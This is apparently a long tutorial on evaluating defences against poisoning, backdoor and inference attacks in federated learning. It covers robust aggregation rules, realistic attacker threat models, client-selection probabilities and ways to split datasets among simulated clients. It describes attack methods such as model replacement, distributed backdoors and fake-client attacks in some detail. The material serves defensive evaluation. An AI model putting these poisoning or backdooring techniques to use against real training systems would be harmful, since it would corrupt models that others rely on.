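# How to test defences against attacks on federated and distributed machine learning

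## How federated learning works, how it is attacked and how it is defended

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server. The server combines the results and sends the improved model back. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

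The owners do not have to hand over their data, but the arrangement has two weaknesses. The server cannot inspect the data behind a result, so a participant can damage the shared model by sending a corrupted result, an attack known as poisoning. The results also carry traces of the private data, which anyone who sees the results may try to recover. Researchers have proposed many defences. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found that the field had no guidelines for evaluating such defences.

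### One round of training

A participant in federated learning is a client, and the change to the model's parameters that it sends back is an update. Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some clients. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
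2. Those clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server combines the updates by an aggregation rule, normally a weighted mean. It may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the model.

Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ reaches by local training, and $p_k$ for client $k$'s share of all the training examples in that round. The averaging formula is then

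$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k p_k\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t).$$

The difference in brackets is client $k$'s update. A client that holds 600 of the round's 6,000 examples has a weight of 0.1.

FedSGD and FedAvg differ in how much work clients do before they report to the server. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which the model's error on its data rises fastest, and the server takes one step against the weighted mean of these gradients. In FedAvg, each client takes several gradient steps on its own data before reporting. McMahan and colleagues control the number of steps through the number of passes $E$ over the local data and the batch size $B$. A client with 600 examples, five passes and batches of ten takes 300 local steps. One pass with the whole local dataset as a single batch is equivalent to FedSGD. In their experiments, the extra local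 work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which helps because phones have slow uplinks and fairly fast processors.

Averaging whole models does not always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When the two models had started from the same parameters, the average was better than either model. Clients in FedAvg likewise start each round from the same model.

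### Phones, hospitals, data centres and peers

Cross-device training involves a very large population of small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round, and typical training at 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the chosen devices are likely to drop out. A device will probably take part only once, so a defence that relies on a client's past behaviour has little data to use. Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, which are nearly always available and take part in every round under a fixed identity.

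Data-parallel training in a data centre follows much the same loop, with many machines computing gradients and a server averaging them. But one operator holds all the data and can shuffle them so that each machine has a similar sample. Honest machines then send nearly the same gradient, apart from sampling noise, which makes a corrupted gradient easier to spot. The early theory of robust training assumed that honest gradients were this similar. Federated clients keep their own data, which may differ from one client to another, so honest updates can point in quite different directions. Data that differ in this way are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

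Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each client takes a training step on its own data, then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours in a network, and the clients' models gradually become more alike. Direct links between clients are easier to set up between organisations than between phones, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). Each client has to judge for itself the parameters its neighbours send.

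### The attacks

A poisoning attacker may control only the data on some clients, or the updates those clients send. Data poisoning changes the training examples and leaves the rest of the protocol unchanged. The simplest form is label flipping. In a digit-recognition task, for example, the attacker changes each label $y$ to $9-y$, so a 0 is labelled 9. In model poisoning, the attacker is stronger because they write the update directly and can send any numbers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, add a hybrid group, in which the attacker trains on poisoned data and also manipulates the training or enlarges the resulting update.

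Against a plain mean, one model poisoner is enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single attacker who knows the other updates can force any fixed weighted sum to equal whatever vector it likes. With $n$ equally weighted clients and a desired result $u$, it sends $n \cdot u$ minus the sum of the honest updates. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a machine that may behave in any way whatever, through malice or through a fault.)

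Attacks also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. For example, a self-driving car might read a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. A backdoored model can score normally on ordinary test data, so normal accuracy does not rule out an attack.

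Inference attacks try to learn about the training data rather than change the model. The attacker may be the server, which is usually assumed to be honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update. Membership inference determines whether a given record, or a given client's data, was used in training. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016 that if a language model takes word counts as input and a client sends its total gradient, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. They expected the sum of many gradients from a dense network to be harder to attack, but not safe.

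Non-IID data make both poisoning and privacy inference worse, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025). Poisoners can exploit the skew in local updates, and differences in distribution help an attacker infer whose data were used in training.

### The defences

The largest family of poisoning defences replaces the mean with a robust aggregation rule. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two such rules that work on each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for that parameter. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed share of values from the top and bottom, then averages the rest.

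Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole update. The server assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. MultiKrum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, five clients have equal weight, and the honest clients send values near 1. The table shows the outcome for different attackers, using a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values.

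| Updates received (attackers' values last) | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, and −20 | −3.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, and 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, and −20, −20 | −7.4 | 0.9 | −6.03 |
| 1.0, 1.1, and −20, −20, −20 | −11.58 | −20 | −13.0 |

In the first row, the mean has the wrong sign, while both robust rules stay close to the honest average of 1.05. Krum with $f=1$ would also return 1.0, because the updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie with a score of 0.02, against about 878 for −20, and Krum breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered client. In the second row, the attacker sends an unremarkable 0.8, which moves the median by 0.05, the same amount as −20 does, and no outlier test would catch it.

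Clipping limits how much any one client can change the average. The server, or the client's own software, shrinks every update longer than a threshold down to that threshold. As *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) explains, honest updates pass unchanged if the threshold exceeds their usual length, and a malicious one cannot exceed it. With a threshold of 1.5 in the first row, −20 becomes −1.5 and the mean is 0.54, so the attacker halves the step instead of reversing it.

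Other defences try to identify the attackers. FLDetector gives each client a suspicion score and removes clients with high scores. Loss-based rejection compares the model's error with and without a given update and rejects updates that raise it. FLTrust requires the server to have a small dataset of its own. It keeps all the clients but weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on that dataset. FedRecover is used only after an attack and estimates what the honest training history would have been.

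The main privacy defences are differential privacy and secure aggregation. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one client can change what the system releases, and developers usually achieve it by clipping updates and adding random noise. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. It is hard to combine with most of the poisoning defences above, because a server that sees only the sum cannot take a median or score clients.

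### Why a proof does not replace an experiment

Many robust aggregation rules have proven guarantees, but these hold only under conditions on the attackers and the honest clients. Those conditions are hard to check, so the rules still need testing.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the definition of robustness that most current theory uses. Let $S$ be any set of $n-f$ updates, standing for the honest ones, with mean $\bar{x}_S$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all possible inputs,

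$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

The squared error of the rule is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. In the first row of the table, that variance is 0.0125 and the median's squared error is 0.0025, a ratio of 0.2. $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the worst ratio any inputs could produce, and no rule can bring it below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for one attacker among five clients. For training as a whole, they proved that the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss falls to at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that vanishes over the rounds. $G^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients. If those gradients differ widely, the guarantee permits a large error that more training will not remove.

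In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) separated the error caused by differences between clients from the error caused by random sampling of training batches. Momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, removes the sampling error. The error from client differences remains, and they proved that it is unavoidable for the methods they studied.

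Attackers must be fewer than half of the clients for any guarantee to hold, and most rules need an explicit limit on their number. The proof for the trimmed mean requires the server to trim a share of values from each end at least as large as the attackers' share of clients. The third row of the table breaks that condition with one extra attacker, and the result goes from 1.0 to −6.03. Krum's proof needs $2f+2<n$ for $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, so five clients can cover only one attacker. Such conditions are hard to meet in small federations. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of collaborations between a few hospitals, considers bucketing, which averages clients in random groups before applying a robust rule. Its guarantee needs more than $2f$ groups of at least two clients, which is impossible with four hospitals, or with six if two are malicious.

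The spread of honest updates is even harder to bound. Krum's original proof requires the standard deviation of an honest gradient to be small relative to the true gradient, at most about 24% of its size for five clients and one attacker. As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so the condition eventually fails unless the noise shrinks too. Later theory instead assumes that the variance between honest clients' gradients is at most a fixed $G^2$, which can fail even in very simple problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a least-squares example with two honest clients, one data point each and one parameter $\theta$. The clients' gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so their variance is $\theta^2/4$, and no fixed $G^2$ bounds that for every $\theta$.

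Their remedy lets the variance grow with the size of the overall gradient, at a rate $B$:

$$\text{variance of honest gradients} \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\text{overall honest gradient}\|^2.$$

This covers more problems but lowers the share of attackers that any algorithm can tolerate from one half to $1/(2+B^2)$. At $B=1$ the limit is a third of the clients, and at $B=2$ it is a sixth. The operator of a real system does not know $B$ or $G$, because both describe only the honest clients and the server does not know which clients are honest. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) treats the origin of the two constants as an open question and works it out for regression. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) still needs a bound on the differences between clients and describes robustness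 as unachievable without one.

Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds can be too loose to choose between defences. Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in experiments, but for years it had no proof of robustness. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof and showed that earlier bounds for Krum, which their discoverers had called tight, were loose. For five clients and one attacker, the paper's formulas put the best possible $\kappa$ between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages four updates. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't determine which rule is better in the worst case at this size.

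A guarantee may also cover a different outcome from the one the attacker is after. Krum's theorem is about convergence to a model that works well on the main task, and its proof allows the rule to select a malicious update that lies close enough to honest ones. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports that, in an experiment with ten clients, Krum picked the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model still performed well on its main task, but it also made the errors the attacker wanted. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) states that attackers who stay within the normal variation of honest gradients can add a small deviation each round until training diverges, even under a robust rule, unless momentum or another technique reduces that variation.

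Experiments are also limited, because their results may not hold for other attacks or data. Alongside their proofs, Yin and colleagues ran a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, split at random among 40 machines, two of which trained on flipped labels. Accuracy with the plain mean fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median kept 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. This is good evidence that both defences work against label flipping on evenly mixed data, but it is weak evidence about other conditions. In *ByzFL*, which describes a software library for such tests, González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) ran the trimmed mean with clipping and a further averaging step on very uneven data, with ten honest clients and two attackers. This combination held up well under one optimised attack but did badly under the other two they tried.

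## Deciding what the attacker can do

The result of a poisoning test depends heavily on the attacker the tester assumes. The tester has to specify how many clients the attacker controls, how often the server picks those clients, what they know, whether they work together and how much computing time they have. For years, tests of untargeted poisoning commonly gave the attacker 20% to 50% of the clients, in federations of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that such attackers do not exist in real deployments. Most later work on realistic attackers builds on that paper or disputes it.

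### The share of compromised clients

Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Model poisoning requires breaking into each phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues list the options: buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or exploit security holes through a popular app. The attacker must then evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires no break-in. They base these limits on surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of compromised phones.

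At these shares, the simulated attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one point under robust aggregation rules, and simple clipping did as well as the more elaborate rules. The plain mean also kept most of its accuracy. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, the paper gives two sets of figures for the plain mean's losses. Data poisoning lowered accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10 according to the introduction, but by about 5 and 2 according to the results section. The paper describes a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service, so neither set of losses is negligible by its own standard.

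The cost of hijacking phones is irrelevant to a small federation. If five hospitals train together and one is malicious, the attacker controls 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely among hospitals and banks because they are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. But contracts do little to stop an intruder or a faulty data pipeline from corrupting a hospital's updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated data poisoning by the customers or patients of 50 organisations and found no effect, because honest participants far outnumbered the poisoners. Five hospitals would not have that protection if one sent bad updates.

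Fake clients require no break-in either. If anyone can register, an attacker can run many copies of an app in phone emulators on one computer. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the costs of attacks in *Fake or Compromised?*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 1,000 honest clients and the median as the aggregation rule. They assumed that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app. The mixed attack used a generative model, trained on one compromised client's images, to produce data for the fake clients.

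| Attacker with 10% of all clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy (76.1% without an attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake clients | $112 | 49.0% |
| 1 compromised and 110 fake clients | $111 | 33.5% |
| 100 compromised clients | $10,000 | 33.1% |

The large difference in cost depends on the assumption that one device in a hundred has the app. If every hijacked device had it, 100 compromised clients would cost $100. Data from one real client made the fake clients nearly as harmful to accuracy as real ones, and this result does not depend on prices. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri can keep large numbers of fake clients out, so the threat is to systems with weaker checks on who may join.

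Large shares can also be worth testing even where they are unlikely. Security testers conventionally study the worst case, and Shejwalkar and colleagues give this as the main reason for the high shares in earlier work. Testers should use shares an attacker could reach when estimating the risk to a particular system, and go up to the largest share a defence is supposed to tolerate when checking its claims. Testing several shares, and reporting them as numbers of clients as well as percentages, serves both purposes.

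### How often the server picks an attacker

In cross-device training, a compromised client can do nothing until the server picks it. Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ clients are compromised and that the server picks $n$ clients at random each round. The number of attackers among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing cards without putting them back:

$$P(k \text{ attackers}) = \frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-m}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

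Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. If 10 of 100 clients are compromised and the server picks 10 clients per round, it picks no compromised clients in 33% of rounds, one in 41%, two in 20%, three in 5%, and four or more in 0.8%.

This variation matters for robust aggregation. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values can tolerate two attackers, twice the average number in this example. But 6% of rounds have three or more, or about 120 in a training run of 2,000 rounds. A test that places exactly one attacker in every round would never include these cases. Mozaffari and colleagues avoid the problem for the trimmed mean and MultiKrum by giving the server the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server would not know.

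The chance of picking an attacker depends on the compromised share and the number of clients picked, and hardly at all on the size of the population:

| Clients | Compromised | Picked per round | Rounds with at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 | 67% |
| 34,000 | 3 (about 0.01%) | 50 | 0.4% |
| 34,000 | 34 (0.1%) | 50 | 4.9% |
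| 1 billion | 100,000 (0.01%) | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 (0.01%) | 5,000 | 39% |

An attacker who controls a small share of the clients can appear in far fewer rounds in a simulation that picks 50 clients per round than in a system that picks 5,000.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the plain mean's good results to random client selection. Their FEMNIST simulation had 34,000 clients and picked 50 per round for 500 rounds, so three compromised clients would take part in about two rounds in total. But they also note that a single model poisoner, once picked, stops a plain mean from learning any further. The chance that at least one of the three is picked during the 500 rounds is about 89%. The small reported loss is probably due largely to their scoring, which takes the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, including rounds before the attack. To use that best model instead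 of the final one, an operator would need to have kept old models and have clean test data.

Khan and colleagues ran a larger test on posts from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its 342,477 users served as clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds to train a small language model. The attackers sent updates that pointed against the average honest update. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack did serious damage to the plain mean, but below 2% it had no effect. (Another passage in the paper puts the threshold at 5%.)

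Rare selection of attackers cannot fully explain this result. Two per cent is nearly 7,000 clients, enough for at least one attacker to take part in 64% of rounds. A single model poisoner can dictate the result of a plain mean, so either the attack in this test was far from the worst possible or something else limited the damage. The server's optimiser, Adam, may have done so, because it scales each step by the size of recent updates. The experiment is weak evidence that a plain mean is safe, although it is good evidence that this attack fails on this task when attackers control a small share of clients.

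In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise research that lets attackers take part in every round or in rounds of their choice. In their example, the server picks 10% of clients each round, so they calculate the chance of an attack lasting five rounds as $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible".

That figure is correct for one named client. An attacker who controls 10 of 100 clients needs the server to pick at least one of them each round, and the chance of that in five successive rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Such a streak is almost certain in a long training run, and the first takes about 19 rounds on average to complete, compared with about 111,000 for a named client. The objection therefore applies only to attacks that need the same client every time.

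Their other example is sounder. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten that the server picks. The hypergeometric formula gives 69, and 71 is the answer if the server can pick the same client twice. Either way, a test in which the attacker controls four of the ten picked clients in every round assumes that it controls most of the federation.

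Random selection especially weakens attacks that need several attackers in the same round. The distributed backdoor attack splits a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, into pieces, and each attacker trains on one piece. Its inventors assumed that the server picks the attackers together at a fixed frequency, and found the attack stronger than one with an undivided trigger. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with random selection, 10% of clients malicious and updates combined by a plain mean. Both triggers had the same number of pixels. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants, averaged over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds.

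| Dataset | Clients picked per round | Undivided trigger | Divided trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| FEMNIST | 30 of 3,550 | 65.2% | 0.2% |

When Dao and colleagues restored the original selection pattern, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer, which supports their explanation that attackers had been missing their partners. On CIFAR-10, four attackers would be selected together in under 1% of rounds. The explanation is less convincing on FEMNIST, where an average round had three attackers and about a third of rounds had four or more. The trigger was only four pixels wide, so its pieces may have been too small to learn.

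Published tests also differ in their attack schedules. Dao and colleagues found that some have an attacker strike in a single round with an enlarged update, some have an attacker strike at fixed intervals, and some have all attackers take part throughout a set period. Success rates from different schedules are not comparable, so a test should use random selection as its main case and label any other schedule as an assumption.

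### What the attackers know and share

Many strong attacks start from the average honest update and shift it just far enough to get past the defence. Khan and colleagues let their attacker see every honest update by default and give it control of 20% of the clients, a common share in earlier studies. Chen and colleagues object that an attacker who relies on seeing every honest update would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its updates, and could then miss the server's deadline. They let their attackers see only one another's past updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues also limit the attacker to data on compromised clients.

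Restricting the attacker in this way may matter less than it seems, because an attacker can estimate honest updates from a little real data. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, again with 10% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by 49 points when the attacker had 100 compromised clients, by 48 points with five compromised clients and generated data for 106 fake ones, and by 35 points with a single compromised client.

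When the attacker copied the five clients' images instead of generating new ones, the loss was only 6.5 points. The copies produced nearly identical updates, so the attacker learned little about how honest updates vary. Fake clients with no real data caused a loss of 1.3 points, but they also used a cruder attack that pushes the model towards random parameters, so part of the difference is due to the method rather than the missing data.

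Attackers may also know how the defence works. Security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret keys (Kerckhoffs's principle). Shejwalkar and colleagues apply this principle to clipping, so their attacker knows the threshold and sends updates of exactly the permitted length. The attacker in Khan and colleagues' tests also knows the aggregation rule, while the one in Dao and colleagues' benchmark does not. A defence may do worse once attackers learn how it works, so testing it only against uninformed attackers does not show that it is robust.

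How much an attacker knows about the model depends on the type of access. A model poisoner sees the current model whenever the server picks one of its clients, but a data poisoner may not know the model's architecture. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a label-flipping attack that uses a substitute model to choose the most harmful wrong labels. The attack did less damage when the substitute's architecture differed from the real model's.

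If one person controls all the malicious clients, the tester can reasonably assume that they collude, but still has to decide what they share. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two methods for making a backdoor outlast the attack, depended heavily on the attackers using the same training data. With different datasets, the attackers' updates pointed in different directions and honest training erased the backdoor more easily. Several earlier studies had used a common dataset without treating it as an important choice. An attacker could copy data between its clients, but testers should say when a result depends on shared data.

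### How much computing time the attackers have

Servers may discard late updates, so an attack that takes too long can fail. IBA, a backdoor attack, trains a separate network to generate triggers and continues until the trigger works well enough on the attacker's own copy of the model. Dao and colleagues point out that this training could delay the whole round. Their software can impose a time limit on clients and record how long each one trains. Other attacks update a shared trigger every round, which adds communication between the attackers.

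The right limit on the attacker's computation depends on the kind of client. A hijacked phone has only a phone's processor, but fake clients can run on a powerful computer. The attacker can also do some work before the round, such as training a generative model, and compute only the final update during it.

Time also limits how much poisoned data a phone can use. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the practical maximum at 100 times the size of the average client's dataset. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, data poisoning by up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect even at 1,000 times the average. They therefore suggest capping the number of examples per client as a low-overhead defence against data poisoning.

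### Idealised and practical settings compared

Chen and colleagues built a library, TFLlib, to find out how much such assumptions change the results. They simulated 100 clients, picked 10 at random each round, and combined their updates with a plain mean and no poisoning defence. They ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets, which covered images, text and tables, with between 1% and 10% of clients malicious. They averaged attack success over the last tenth of training.

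In the idealised setting, all clients had equally good devices and connections and, except on FEMNIST, evenly mixed data. In the practical setting, the data were uneven and each client received a device score and a connection score between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off at both ends, so low values were the most likely. Clients with high device scores trained for fewer passes over their data, and those with high connection scores were more likely to have their updates rejected. This simple model of a phone network treats the two scores as independent, although a cheap phone may well have a poor connection too.

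Several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets in the idealised setting. In the practical one, the results varied widely by attack and dataset:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, a backdoor based on rare inputs stayed effective. The distributed backdoor, Neurotoxin and model replacement, which enlarges an update so that it dominates the average, did much worse.
- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, the distributed backdoor did well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at the same point.
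- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding malicious clients did not always make the attack stronger. Some of these exceptions could be due to chance, because with so few attackers the result depends heavily on which clients are malicious and when the server picks them.

Model replacement's weak results may also come partly from the rules of the test. Chen and colleagues do not allow a practical attacker to enlarge updates, because they found that doing so can noticeably harm normal accuracy. Model replacement would probably do badly under that rule. When Dao and colleagues allowed enlarged updates, model replacement achieved over 95% success on two language tasks with 10% of clients malicious. Normal accuracy on one of the tasks fell by a little over three points at the start of the attack and then recovered. A realistic attacker could therefore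 choose to enlarge updates, at least when the server does not clip them.

The comparison supports Chen and colleagues' main claim that success in an idealised simulation is a poor guide to success elsewhere, but it does not identify the cause. They attribute the gap partly to random selection, but the two settings, as they define them, differ in data, devices and connections all at once. To measure the effect of selection, a tester would have to hold those three constant and compare random selection with a fixed attack schedule.

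## Choosing the data, its division among clients and the training method

A defence can look strong because the learning task is hard to damage, or because honest clients' data are so alike that a corrupted update stands out. Slow training can make an attack look dangerous by giving it thousands of rounds to take effect. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers, identified six such pitfalls and counted how common each was.

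| Pitfall | How common in the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Datasets on which attacks do little damage | about 30% rely on MNIST alone |
| Evenly mixed client data | about 50% |
| Slow training algorithms | about 40% use FedSGD |
| Limited settings | only 24% test cross-device training |
| Weak attacks | about 40% use only simple ones, such as random noise or flipped labels |
| Global accuracy only | only 4% report results for individual clients |

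Not all of these choices are mistakes. For example, a defence meant for a group of hospitals doesn't need a cross-device test. The MNIST figure is broader than it looks, because *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the survey, also counted papers that used several datasets but drew important conclusions from MNIST alone.

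Khan and colleagues re-tested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover to find out how much such choices change the results. In most of their tests, 20% of clients were malicious.

### Easy and hard datasets

Khan and colleagues trained models with FedAvg and the trimmed mean while the malicious clients ran a model-poisoning attack designed for that rule. The 2023 paper by Khan and colleagues gives these accuracies:

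| Dataset | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% | 32 |

The 2025 paper gives the accuracy loss as under 1% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, the largest loss. The earlier figures suggest that 50% was instead the accuracy left after the attack. On either set of figures, a tester who used only MNIST would wrongly conclude that the trimmed mean works well against 20% malicious clients.

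The other two defences also did worse on harder data. FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, even after Khan and colleagues added noise to the images or labels. But it found none on FEMNIST. FedRecover raised an MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below its level before the attack, but left accuracy 11 points below that level on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10.

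Khan and colleagues plausibly attribute these differences to the complexity of the task, but the datasets differed in other ways too. FEMNIST had 300 clients with their own handwriting, while the other datasets had 100 clients with artificially divided data, and the model for CIFAR-10 was larger. Attacks can also succeed on MNIST under some training methods. With FedSGD and the trimmed mean, accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. The safest check is to run the same attack with no defence. If the attack barely harms the undefended model, the test cannot show that a defence works.

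The choice of dataset can also change which defences look good. Dao and colleagues tested the same backdoor attacks and defences on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with 10% of clients malicious. The table gives the attack success rate, so lower is better for the defence. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Attack | Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
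| Fixed trigger | Median | 59.5% | 26.4% |
| Fixed trigger | Geometric median | 81.0% | 99.4% |
| Backdoor based on rare inputs | Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| Enlarged updates in a single round | Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% |

Which dataset is harder depends on the attack. Testing Krum on FEMNIST alone would miss its weakness against enlarged updates, and using only CIFAR-10 would understate its weakness against rare inputs.

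### Two ways to split a dataset artificially

MNIST and CIFAR-10 come as single collections, so the tester has to divide them among simulated clients. A random division gives every client a similar mix of classes. Most testers use a Dirichlet split or a Fang split to make the mix differ between clients.

A Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of shares that add up to one. When its parameter $\alpha$ is large, the shares are nearly equal. When $\alpha$ is small, one or two shares take most of the total. Testers use it in two different ways:

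- **Drawing a mix of classes for each client.** *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws each client's class shares from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall mix of classes. The tester can still give every client the same number of examples.
- **Sharing out each class among the clients.** *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) draws one random number $X_i^{(k)}$ for each class $i$ and client $k$ from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$. If class $i$ has $N_i$ examples, client $k$ receives $N_i X_i^{(k)} / \sum_j X_i^{(j)}$ of them. Clients end up with different amounts of data as well as different classes.

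The same $\alpha$ produces different amounts of skew in the two methods. With ten equally common classes, the per-client method, $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, gives each class a parameter of $\alpha/10$. Under the per-class method with many clients, a client's mix behaves roughly as if each class had the full $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the chance that two random examples from one client belong to the same class is about 70% under the per-client method and about 25% under the per-class method, compared with 10% for evenly mixed data. Dao and colleagues found that papers on backdoors used values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which are comparable only if the papers used the same method.

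The Fang split takes its name from the first author of a 2020 study of poisoning attacks. For a dataset with $C$ classes, the tester:

1. divides the clients into $C$ groups, one for each class;
2. sends each example to the group for its class with probability $b$, and otherwise to one of the other groups at random;
3. gives the example to a random client in that group.

In group $i$, a fraction $b$ of each client's examples therefore comes from class $i$, and a fraction $(1-b)/(C-1)$ comes from each other class. (Khan and colleagues give the second fraction as $b/(C-1)$, but the fractions then add up to one only when $b$ is a half.) With ten classes, $b=0.1$ gives evenly mixed data, and at $b=0.9$ nine tenths of a client's examples come from one class. With 100 clients, each group has ten clients whose data are almost interchangeable, and all clients have about the same number of examples.

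*Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures how uneven a split is by the average distance between each client's class shares and the overall shares:

$$D=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\sum_i |q_{ki}-p_i|.$$

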